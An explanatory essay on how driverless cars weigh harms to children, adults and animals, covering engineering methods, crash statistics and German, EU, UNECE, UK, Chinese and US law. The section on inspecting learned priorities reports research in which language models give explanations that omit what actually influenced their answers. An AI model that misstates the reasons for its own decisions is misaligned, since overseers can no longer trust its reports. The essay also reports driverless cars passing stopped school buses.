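A soldier may have to decide whether an enemy is surrendering, whether an order is lawful and whether a target is worth the civilian deaths. A car needs to estimate speeds and gaps and predict who might step into the road. It can often slow down or stop when its software can't work out what is happening, although stopping isn't always safe.

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that society has already specified most of what a car needs. They see driving as a social contract, set out in traffic law and court decisions, under which road users owe each other a duty of care. They reduce the contract to three ranked rules: maintain that duty to everybody, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

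Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer on the team, explains the approach in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). He says the duty of care comes down to a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a reasonable speed. If somebody makes a mistake and ends up in front of the car, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid them without endangering anyone else. Gerdes thinks a car should never compare the value of people's lives.

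The rules still leave engineers with decisions to make. The Uniform Vehicle Code, on which American states base their traffic laws, requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance. The company Mobileye has turned this into a formula, part of an approach called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A simplified version for two cars travelling at the same speed is

$$\text{gap} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}$$

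where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the delay before the following car brakes, and $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{front}}$ are the decelerations of the following car and the car in front. At 30 mph with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the gap is 4 metres if both cars brake at 7 m/s². If the front car might brake at 8 m/s² and the following car might manage only 6, the gap is nearly 8 metres. The formula doesn't tell engineers which assumptions are reasonable.

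D'Amato and colleagues accept that this step takes human judgement, and want such programming decisions held to the standard of reasonableness that applies to people. Engineers have plenty of time to think about these decisions, but must make them for thousands of streets they have never seen.

The approach works well for a child who runs out, since the car should brake fully and not swerve into anyone. It is less helpful for a dog, because the duties road users owe are to drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. D'Amato's team put care for humans first and rule out unreasonable risks, but a planner would still need a number for how much risk to the driver behind is reasonable to spare a dog.

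### Testing for common sense

Another response is to test the car's behaviour without first writing down everything that makes it right. De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*. A driving test covers only a small part of what people will need on the road, and examiners assume that common sense will supply the rest. De Freitas and colleagues think examiners probably shouldn't assume the same of driverless cars, so the cars' tests should cover common sense as well as the road rules.

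*Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*, from Inside Autonomous Vehicles, lists six goals for a driverless car's behaviour: it should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. Uniform means that the car treats situations alike if they seem alike, and explainable means that people can follow the cause and effect behind what it did.

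For the small figure, testers could show the car a dog alone, then a dog with a lead stretching back behind a van, then a woman with an empty lead and no dog in sight. They could also change an irrelevant detail, such as the van's colour, and check that the car brakes the same way. The six qualities can conflict. The safest response to the lead may be uncomfortable for passengers, for example, so testers would still have to decide which quality matters more.

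How much testers can conclude from a pass depends on the number and variety of the tests. If a car handles 300 randomly chosen scenes without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 100 scenes of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 scenes without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a track. Neither result applies to kinds of scene that the testers left out.

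Purves and his co-authors also object that a machine never acts for moral reasons, even when it does the right thing, and no behavioural test can answer that. Gibea and Uszkai (2026) accept this objection in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*. They think a car can't have phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, because it can't deliberate or understand why an action is right. They want engineers to aim for "functional" phronesis, which means behaving as a wise driver would in a particular place.

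That seems the right aim, because a child in the road needs the car to stop, whatever makes it stop. But knowing a driver's reasons also helps people predict what the driver will do. A driver who brakes out of concern for children will probably brake for a child in a dinosaur costume, while software that has learned to react to the usual shape of a child might not.

### Learning from human drivers

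In *Moral Machines* (2009), the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish two ways to build morality into a machine. In a top-down approach, designers turn a moral theory or a set of principles into rules. The weights and ranked rules described earlier are top-down methods. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples or experience, somewhat as a child does. Wallach and Allen expected that designers would need both.

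The simplest bottom-up method for driving is imitation. Engineers record what the sensors detected at each moment, $s_i$, and what the human driver did, $a_i$. They then adjust the network's internal numbers, $\theta$, to make its own choices, $f_\theta(s_i)$, as close as possible to the driver's:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left(a_i - f_\theta(s_i)\right)^2$$

This formula rewards matching the average driver, which can be dangerous. If half the drivers steer left around a dog and half steer right, the average path leads straight into the dog. Newer networks avoid this by predicting several possible paths with a probability for each.

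A network trained to imitate human drivers can also copy their slow reactions. If the drivers in the recordings braked 1.5 seconds after a figure appeared, the network may learn to brake only once a figure has been visible for that long. At 30 mph, that delay would nearly double the car's stopping distance.

Engineers can remove recordings that end in a collision, but bad driving that happened to end well is harder to remove. Someone who drives too fast past parked cars will usually leave a recording that looks as successful as a careful driver's, because children rarely run out.

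In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a subtler fault called causal confusion. If a network can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, it may learn to brake in response to the light rather than to somebody in the road. It would match the recordings very well but fail when it had to drive. In the same way, a network might learn to brake for children mainly when the cars around it are braking, which would work in traffic but not on an empty street.

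Gibea and Uszkai recognise the danger of treating a habit as good because it is common. They propose that people pick out examples of wise driving and use them to train cars for particular cities. Choosing the examples would be hard. At one junction in Bucharest, drivers heading straight on or left routinely break the traffic rules by crossing a painted island, which frees a lane for others. Gibea and Uszkai regard this as wise cooperation that puts nobody in danger. But a pedestrian halfway across a road might stop on such an island, and a network trained to copy these drivers would have learned to enter a place where people may feel safe.

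Gerdes told Stanford HAI that some people in the industry want driverless cars to speed when human drivers do, and that he sees no legal basis for it. His colleagues add that if the cars follow the traffic code strictly, lawmakers can change how they drive by changing the code. A car that copies local habits would change only when people drove differently and engineers retrained it.

### Learning from ratings and text

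Engineers can also ask people to compare possible paths, then train software to prefer the paths those people choose. Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset, released in 2025, includes people's ratings of alternative paths through unusual scenes. Raters can favour a response that is faster than any human driver could manage, so software trained this way need not react as slowly as people do.

A common way to turn such comparisons into scores assumes that

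$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two paths. Suppose 95 per cent of raters prefer a smooth stop at a red light to a jerky one, while 80 per cent prefer sparing a dog to hitting it, because the others worry about the car behind. The differences in score are 2.9 and 1.4. A planner that used these numbers as costs would treat a jerky stop as twice as bad as hitting a dog, although hardly any of the raters would agree. Like the scores from the driving simulator, these reflect how widely people agree, not how much they care. Engineers could reduce this problem by asking raters to choose between a jerky stop that spares the dog and a smooth drive that hits it.

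The choice of raters also matters. People who imagine themselves as passengers may favour comfort, and few are likely to imagine being the child. Cecchini and colleagues note that several scholars want to combine ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. That might correct some careless ratings, but experts may also disagree about how much weight to give harm to dogs.

Language models answer the argument against rules better than a longer list would, because they offer a way to use facts that nobody listed. Waymo has described a component of its system that it trained using Gemini, Google's family of AI models. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the component can signal that the car should consider another route even if the road beside the fire is clear. A model that has learned from huge amounts of text and images might also connect an empty lead and a shouted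 name with a missing dog.

But such a model also learns false beliefs, stereotypes and sentimentality about some animals and not others from what people write. People write far more about dogs than about hedgehogs, which may affect the model's responses even though nobody decided it should.

### Why learned priorities are hard to inspect

Engineers can't look up a single number in a learned model that sets how much it matters to avoid hitting a dog. The numbers that shape its response to dogs also affect other behaviour, so training it on more motorway driving could change how it responds to dogs. Engineers therefore need to repeat their tests after every update.

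Some models can explain their decisions in words, but the explanations may leave out what influenced those decisions. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested this by giving language models examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on later questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. A driving model's explanation could similarly cite a child as the reason it slowed when the actual cause was the brake lights ahead.

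Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, thinks people should judge how the car behaves and worry less about the algorithm. In PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?*, he points out that nobody opens up a driver's brain before hiring them. But employers can assume that a new driver shares most of their common sense, and people who assume the same of a car can be badly wrong. The researcher Wendy Ju told PBS that she was riding in a self-driving car when it began to drift out of its lane. She expected it to notice and correct itself, as a sleepy driver would, but it didn't.

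### Language models on the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested whether the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in the Moral Machine's dilemmas match people's. Like most human players, the models broadly favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from human preferences in other ways. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme than people's. This is partly to be expected, because the human figures average the answers of millions of players who disagree, while a single model may give much the same answer every time.

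*Large-Scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models. Commercial models came fairly close to human judgements, as did open models with more than 10 billion parameters. Among open models, larger ones were generally closer, but newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones. Many models gave too much weight to particular principles.

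In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that how well the models matched human preferences varied considerably by language. A car whose priorities depended on the language of its instructions would fail any requirement that cars behave uniformly.

These results are weak evidence of how a car would drive. The Moral Machine's labels are always certain, a limitation that *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* also raises, so a language model that reads the word "child" skips the hardest part of the task, which is recognising a child. The model also has only two options and cannot choose to slow down earlier. Its training text may have included the experiment or its results.

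*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* rejects such dilemmas as too contrived for any use in engineering or policy. Keeling would still use them to clarify which moral considerations matter, but a model's answers don't serve that purpose well. They add little if they match the human results, and any differences may reflect the model's confusion rather than better moral judgement.

A more useful experiment would extend the simulated-street test suggested earlier for regulators. Researchers could add a lead or harness to the figure and measure how hard the car brakes. They could then ask the system's language model what the car should do and check whether its answers match the braking.

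## What does the law require when a collision cannot be avoided?

European law requires a driverless car to put human life first and forbids it from choosing between people based on age or other personal characteristics. The car may still slow down for children, and in Germany it must. None of the rules described here sets a numerical limit on how much risk to people is acceptable to spare a dog. In 2026 UN experts considered counting animals as road users, but the first global rules for driverless cars went to a vote without that change.

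### What human drivers owe animals

Under the European Commission's approval rules, an automated driving system must obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in. Those traffic rules were written for human drivers, and some affect animals.

Germany's road traffic regulations forbid drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when another vehicle is following them. German courts have generally held that a small animal, such as a hedgehog or a pigeon, isn't a compelling reason if the other vehicle is close behind. If that vehicle then hits the car in front, its driver usually pays most of the damage for following too closely, but the driver who braked may have to pay a share. A deer or a wild boar is a good reason to brake because hitting one can injure the people in the car. Whether a dog is a good reason depends largely on its size and on the traffic.

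The courts are stricter about swerving. In a 1996 insurance case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that swerving for a hare was disproportionate because a hare poses little danger to a car. In 2007 it ruled that a driver who swerved for a fox had not necessarily been grossly negligent.

None of this allows drivers to run animals over when they could safely stop. Germany's Animal Welfare Act makes it an offence to kill a vertebrate without a reasonable cause. Traffic close behind is such a cause, but a manufacturer might struggle to justify programming its cars to ignore dogs on an empty road.

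In the English case *Parkinson v Liverpool Corporation* (1950), a bus driver braked suddenly for a dog, and a passenger who had stood up to get off was thrown down. The Court of Appeal found that the driver had not been negligent because he had reacted as a reasonable person would in an emergency. That reasoning is harder to apply to engineers who had months to decide how a driverless bus should respond.

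In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 also requires drivers to stop after a collision that injures a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. The driver must give their details to anyone with good reason to ask, or else report the accident to the police within 24 hours. The Act doesn't cover cats, foxes or deer, though official advice is to try to find a cat's owner. If a car has nobody in the driver's seat, the company running it would have to carry out these duties, which it could do only if the car detected the collision.

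The German rule on hard braking matters less than it seems to for the small figure between parked cars, because a 45 per cent chance that the figure is a child is surely a compelling reason to brake. It is much less clear that a court would accept a 0.07 per cent chance, the limit in the earlier calculation, as one.

### Germany's ethics commission and the 2021 law

The German government's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. One requires cars to accept harm to animals or property when a collision is unavoidable, if this prevents injury to people. The rule covers any personal injury, so taken literally it would require a car to hit a dog to save a passenger from a bruise.

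The commission also ruled out distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Its rules were only advice, but in 2021 Germany put some of them into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, which covers cars that drive without a human driver in approved areas. These cars need an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one thing or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life having the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

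| | Animals | Choosing between people |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 (advice) | Accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | No distinction by personal features, and no sacrificing of people who are not involved |
| Section 1e, 2021 (binding in Germany) | Not mentioned, but human life has the highest priority | No weighting by personal characteristics |
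| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (binding for EU approval) | Not mentioned, but human life has the highest priority | No weighting by personal characteristics, and people outside the car may not rank below those inside |

Section 1e gives engineers more discretion than the commission did. It gives human life the highest priority and otherwise requires them to consider the importance of what is at stake, so it may allow a car to bruise a passenger to save a dog. It doesn't specify whether a dog matters more than a parked car. German civil law applies property rules to animals unless a special rule provides otherwise, but it states that animals are not things, and since 2002 the constitution has required the state to protect them. On that basis, a car should damage a bumper rather than kill a dog, provided nobody gets hurt.

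The law leaves open whether a car may consider how many people each option puts at risk. Suppose it must expose either three pedestrians or one to a 5 per cent risk each. A planner that adds up the risks would score the options at 0.15 and 0.05 and steer towards the single pedestrian. The wording of section 1e doesn't forbid this, because the number of people in a group isn't a personal characteristic of anyone in it.

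Those who think the law forbids such trade-offs can point to a 2006 decision of Germany's Constitutional Court. The court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The ethics commission took a similar view and banned offsetting victims against one another. But it added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and its members could not fully agree on where the boundary lay.

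Their distinction makes sense if it depends on when the choice is made. Before anybody sets out, nobody knows who will be the one pedestrian and who will be among the three, so a rule that reduces injuries lowers everyone's risk. This assumes people are equally likely to end up in either group, which isn't true of someone who always stays on the pavement. The commission said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved, and Lawlor's argument for safe spaces leads to the same result. The most defensible reading is that a car may consider numbers when everyone at risk is already in its path, but may not steer at someone on the pavement because there is only one of them.

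### What the EU rules require

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. It requires the driving system to adapt its behaviour to safety risks and "give the highest priority to the protection of human life".

Taken literally, that would forbid braking hard for a dog whenever a vehicle is close behind. But it would also forbid driving past parked cars at any useful speed, which the Commission clearly permits. The Commission defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall, for occupants and other road users, than in a manually driven vehicle doing comparable work. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 10 people over a certain distance, a driverless fleet injures 4, and braking hard for dogs would raise this to 4.1 (invented numbers). The text doesn't settle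 whether the extra risk is reasonable. The manufacturer could argue that it is, since the fleet would still injure fewer people than human drivers. An approval authority could reply that the highest priority would then mean very little, because a safe enough fleet could trade human lives for almost anything.

The regulation is much clearer about people inside and outside the car. The system may not prioritise protecting passengers over protecting people outside it. Suppose that steering into a wall carries a 0.2 per cent risk of killing the passenger, while staying on course carries a 0.4 per cent risk of killing a child. A planner that gave passengers triple weight would score the wall at 0.6 and the child at 0.4, so it would stay on course. The rule forbids that weighting, but it would allow a manufacturer to give people outside the car more weight than passengers.

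The ban on using personal characteristics applies when the car cannot avoid putting one human life or another at risk. In that situation, a planner may not treat a child's death as worse than an adult's, regardless of what players of the Moral Machine preferred. It also may not compare years of life lost, because it would have to estimate them from age.

The Commission also says the system's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are. Separate injury curves for people inside and outside vehicles clearly fit this rule. Separate curves for young and old pedestrians are more doubtful, because a planner using them would steer towards a younger, less frail person on the basis of age. Since the ban uses "shall not" and the vulnerability rule uses only "should", engineers are safer using one curve for all pedestrians.

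### Extra caution near children

Slowing down beside a school doesn't conflict with the ban, because at that point the car is allowing for how children behave, not choosing whose life to endanger.

German traffic law goes further, requiring drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. A driverless car has to obey national traffic rules, so in Germany it must by law take special care around children. The surest way to comply is to treat any pedestrian of uncertain age as a possible child, as suggested earlier.

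The law is less clear when a car moves closer to someone else to give a child more room. Pu and colleagues' simulated car kept margins 1.4 times as large for children as for adults. If a child stands at one kerb and an adult at the other, a car following this rule will pass closer to the adult. At low speed, with plenty of room, neither life is at serious risk, so the ban doesn't apply. If the road is too narrow to leave that much room, the car can slow down for both and avoid the legal question.

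A system that detects children poorly protects them less than adults, even though nobody programmed the planner to give them a lower weight. This might break the duty to detect and respond to pedestrians, but it probably doesn't break the separate ban on weighting, which concerns how the system treats risks it has detected.

### Where animals come into the EU rules

Neither the EU's priority rules nor its list of things to detect names animals, so their protection depends partly on how the European Commission defines an emergency. A system may take emergency action when it must act promptly to limit harm to human health or damage to property. A dog with an owner may count as property, but a stray dog or a fox probably doesn't.

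Whether a dog counts as an emergency could matter in a shuttle with standing passengers. Where traffic law sets no specific rule, such a vehicle may normally accelerate or brake at no more than 2.4 m/s², though it may exceed this limit in an emergency. From 30 mph, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, it would need about 41 metres to stop at that rate, compared with 17 metres at 7 m/s². If the software treats a dog as an emergency and brakes hard, the passengers may fall, but if it keeps to the limit, the shuttle may hit a dog it could have avoided.

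After a traffic accident, the system must aim to stop the vehicle, which can't resume normal driving until the system or a human operator has confirmed that it is safe to do so. Passengers must also have a way to ask the vehicle to stop. Both rules would help in cases like that of the San Francisco family whose car drove on after hitting a dog, though only the second would help if the car hadn't detected the collision.

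The vehicle has to record each collision it detects and each emergency manoeuvre, with the time, the place and the software version. The required data doesn't include the label the software gave an object or the scores of the paths it rejected. An investigator with only the required data could therefore tell that the car braked late, but not whether it had mistaken a child for a dog.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the annex that contains the priorities. The amendment mainly concerns cars that park themselves, which manufacturers may now sell in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

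These self-parking cars may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to, and testers place this object behind curves and on ramps. If a manufacturer chose a small child, the tests would show little about whether the car can detect and react to a cat. One requirement does mention animals. A car that isn't allowed to carry anyone while it parks itself may operate only when no person or animal is inside.

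### The first global rules

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common technical rules. In June 2026 the forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States and China.

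Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Each country still has to decide whether to put any of the global technical regulation into national law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

The draft global regulation requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley quotes further duties from the draft: the system's driving must not cause a collision, and if the system can't avoid one, it must "aim to mitigate its severity". Uber's 2018 software would fail that requirement because it didn't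 brake hard when it determined that a collision was unavoidable. But the quoted duty doesn't settle what a system should do when a manoeuvre would make the collision less severe for one person and worse for another. Sidley adds that the draft sets no numerical performance limits.

How demanding the careful driver standard is depends on how the manufacturer models that driver. If a model driver travelling at 30 mph takes 1.5 seconds to react, she will hit a child who appears 15 metres ahead, and the standard would allow the car to do the same. If the manufacturer assumes that she expects children between parked cars, she would already have slowed down. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed that manufacturers should have to explain how they apply the standard and allow for national differences. They could use either a mathematical model of how a careful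 person drives (a "reference driver model") or a description of good behaviour.

Differences between countries would affect how driverless cars treat dogs. A careful German driver doesn't brake hard for a small animal when another car is close behind, but a careful driver in any country would brake for one on an empty road. A safety standard that counts only harm to people would not require the car to brake in either case.

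### Is a dog a road user?

In May 2026, Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI affects animals and other sentient beings, asked UNECE's working party on automated vehicles to include animals in the definition of "other road user". With this short change, any duty owed to other road users could have covered a dog.

According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving. For example, a table in its Annex 5 lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. But some said the definition was critical and asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to explore the proposal at a meeting in Brussels in July, after the June vote.

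Lawmakers can answer the objection about insects by specifying which animals a rule covers. The German offence of killing an animal already applies only to vertebrates, and the British duty to stop applies to eight listed kinds of animal. Either definition would exclude insects, but a rule covering all vertebrates would include mice and frogs, which sensors often can't detect.

A better reason for caution is that if dogs counted as road users, a duty to protect road users would cover a dog and a child without ranking them. Anyone who changed the definition would have to add a rule that people come first and say how far that priority extends. Annex 5 avoids this problem because a manufacturer can prepare for the way dogs move without deciding how much a dog's life is worth. For the same reason, it does little to protect a dog that the car has recognised and could spare by accepting a small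 harm or loss.

UNECE summarises two smaller proposals to change the guidance on how to apply the rules. The first would add animals to the examples of what a car may meet in driving situations and test scenarios. The second would name animals and children as examples of safety-relevant objects, whether they are on the road, beside it or under the vehicle. The stated reason for the second was that neither animals nor children can be expected to respond predictably to signals, traffic rules or conventions.

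The second proposal applies to both the small figure and the cat KitKat. By listing children and animals together, it would prompt a manufacturer to show that its car can handle something small that doesn't follow the rules, which is useful even if the software can't tell whether it has detected a child or an animal. Listing them together does not give them equal value.

Delegates in Brussels resolved nearly 60 requests to change the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, an online database of vehicle rules, summarises the changes they accepted and the topics for a second phase of work, but mentions no decision on animals. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the working party sent the revised guidance to the World Forum in September, for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027.

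Including animals in the definition would now require an amendment to the regulation, a task for the group handling the second phase. That group was due to first meet in The Hague in December 2026. It decides by consensus and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Japan has asked for the same phase to examine end-to-end systems, partly because outsiders can see so little of how these systems reach decisions. An authority would find it hard to enforce a rule on priorities in such a system.

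### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Act itself doesn't rank children, adults and animals. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

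A fall in total deaths could hide a rise in one group. Suppose human drivers would kill 95 adults and 5 children over some period, and driverless cars would kill 50 adults and 8 children. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 58, but children's deaths would rise by more than half. The principles could make such a rise visible by requiring manufacturers to report results for children separately.

China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. GlobalAutoRegs's summary describes rules on how a car must stop when its system can't continue, for example by pulling over to the roadside or, after a severe failure, stopping in its lane. The summary includes no order of priority among people, animals and property. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative told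 UNECE's working party in January that the standard built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions.

The United States has no federal rule on how a driverless car should choose between harms. In voluntary guidance in 2016, the federal government asked manufacturers to consider ethical conflicts openly, but it dropped the topic when it replaced the guidance a year later. NHTSA began another update in July 2026 and is taking comments until July 2027. The proposed chapters include driving competence and behaviour after a crash, but none is devoted to ethics or animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The chapter on behaviour after a crash would be a natural place to cover what a car should do when it may have run over an animal.

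US states make most of the rules for drivers, and these rules vary. New York requires a driver who injures a dog or cat to stop and try to find the owner or tell the police. British law does not extend this duty to cats.

In response to KitKat's death in October 2025, Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution urging California to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. The proposal would not set rules for when a car should brake for a cat.

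## Do driverless cars keep moral rules better than human drivers?

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people, including pedestrians, per mile than average human drivers do. They probably also keep most of the rules of decent driving better, but outsiders can check only some of those rules, and the cars have clearly broken one. For months they drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which didn't affect their crash record because they hit nobody.

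### How well people keep the rules

Most people would agree that drivers should slow down near children, yield to people crossing, drive sober and attentively, stop after a collision, and not hit animals on purpose, but many drivers break these rules.

Speeding is the most common failure. In recent years, roughly half the cars on British roads with a 30 mph limit have exceeded it at the sites where the government measures freely flowing traffic. In the United States, speeding played a part in 29 per cent of road deaths in 2022. Observers for the charity Safe Kids watched more than 40,000 drivers in American school zones in 2009 and found that about one in six was distracted.

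Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit. No company appears to publish the speeds at which its cars pass schools, so outsiders can't check whether the cars slow to well below the limit when children are nearby.

Drivers often fail to yield at crosswalks, and some studies suggest that whether they yield depends on who is waiting. In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three black and three white men, dressed alike, use a marked crosswalk in Portland, Oregon. On average, twice as many cars passed the black men before one stopped, and they waited about a third longer. With only six men, some of the gap could come from how each of them stood or walked. In Las Vegas, Coughenour and colleagues (2020) found that 28 per cent of 461 drivers yielded. The rate was 31 per cent for white pedestrians and 25 per cent for others, a difference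 that could be due to chance in a sample of that size.

Software has no racial attitudes of its own, but it can detect some groups of people less reliably than others, as it does with children. Nobody seems to have published how often driverless cars yield to pedestrians. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, filmed Waymo cars repeatedly failing to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. This shows that the cars don't always yield, but one person's experience at one crosswalk isn't enough to estimate a rate.

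The case for driverless cars is strongest on drunk driving. About three in ten American road deaths happen in crashes where a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. A driverless car can't get drunk or fall asleep, and its sensors cover every direction at once.

Some drivers flee after a collision. AAA's research foundation counted 2,049 deaths in hit-and-run crashes in the United States in 2016. Over the previous decade, hit-and-run drivers killed about one in five of the pedestrians who died on the roads. A driverless car has no motive to flee, but it may drive on if its software doesn't detect the collision, as one did after running over a dog in San Francisco.

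A few drivers also hit animals on purpose. Ashley, Kosloski and Petrie (2007), in *Incidence of Intentional Vehicle–Reptile Collisions*, put model snakes and turtles on a causeway in Ontario, along with other objects for comparison. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of drivers hit a model reptile deliberately. At that rate, if 50 cars pass while a turtle is crossing, the chance that at least one driver would aim for it is about 75 per cent.

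No manufacturer would program a car to hit animals on purpose. But if the car's planning software gives no weight to harming a turtle, the car won't steer around one either. The software can therefore follow the rule against hitting animals on purpose without doing anything to protect them.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, whoever was at fault.

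| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

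(The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.)

The pedestrian result matters most for a child or animal between parked cars. With only seven crashes, chance could have affected the result, but if the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is very likely between 84 and 97 per cent. Waymo's figures don't separate children from adults, and injured animals aren't counted.

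The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. Their rate is still lower than for human drivers. A car that brakes readily for anything in its path might get hit from behind more often, but any such effect hasn't cancelled out the benefits.

The latest of these comparisons published in a scientific journal covers fewer miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles and reported 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures.

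Waymo's researchers base the human baseline on crashes that police recorded in the counties where the company's cars operate. They divide the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles that people drove there, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. If two human drivers collide, both cars count because the total includes the miles driven by both. The researchers then weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

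They also raise the human baseline for injury crashes by nearly half, because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of such crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 89 per cent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians.

The main baseline doesn't adjust for the time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added hourly traffic data for a comparison over 127 million miles. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 am, at two to six times the average, and Waymo's cars did a larger share of their driving at risky times. Compared with human drivers matched for place and hour, the cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 90 per cent fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

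All of that work comes from Waymo's own staff. The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers at the insurers' institute read reports of 736 crashes that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22 per cent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

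The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the cars had driven little there. According to the abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often. Most of their remaining rear-end crashes therefore probably happen because another driver failed to stop.

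### Is the average driver a fair comparison?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or driving a twenty-year-old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' view that comparing expensive new cars with all human-driven cars mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Streetsblog NYC's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its headline that human drivers set too low a standard.

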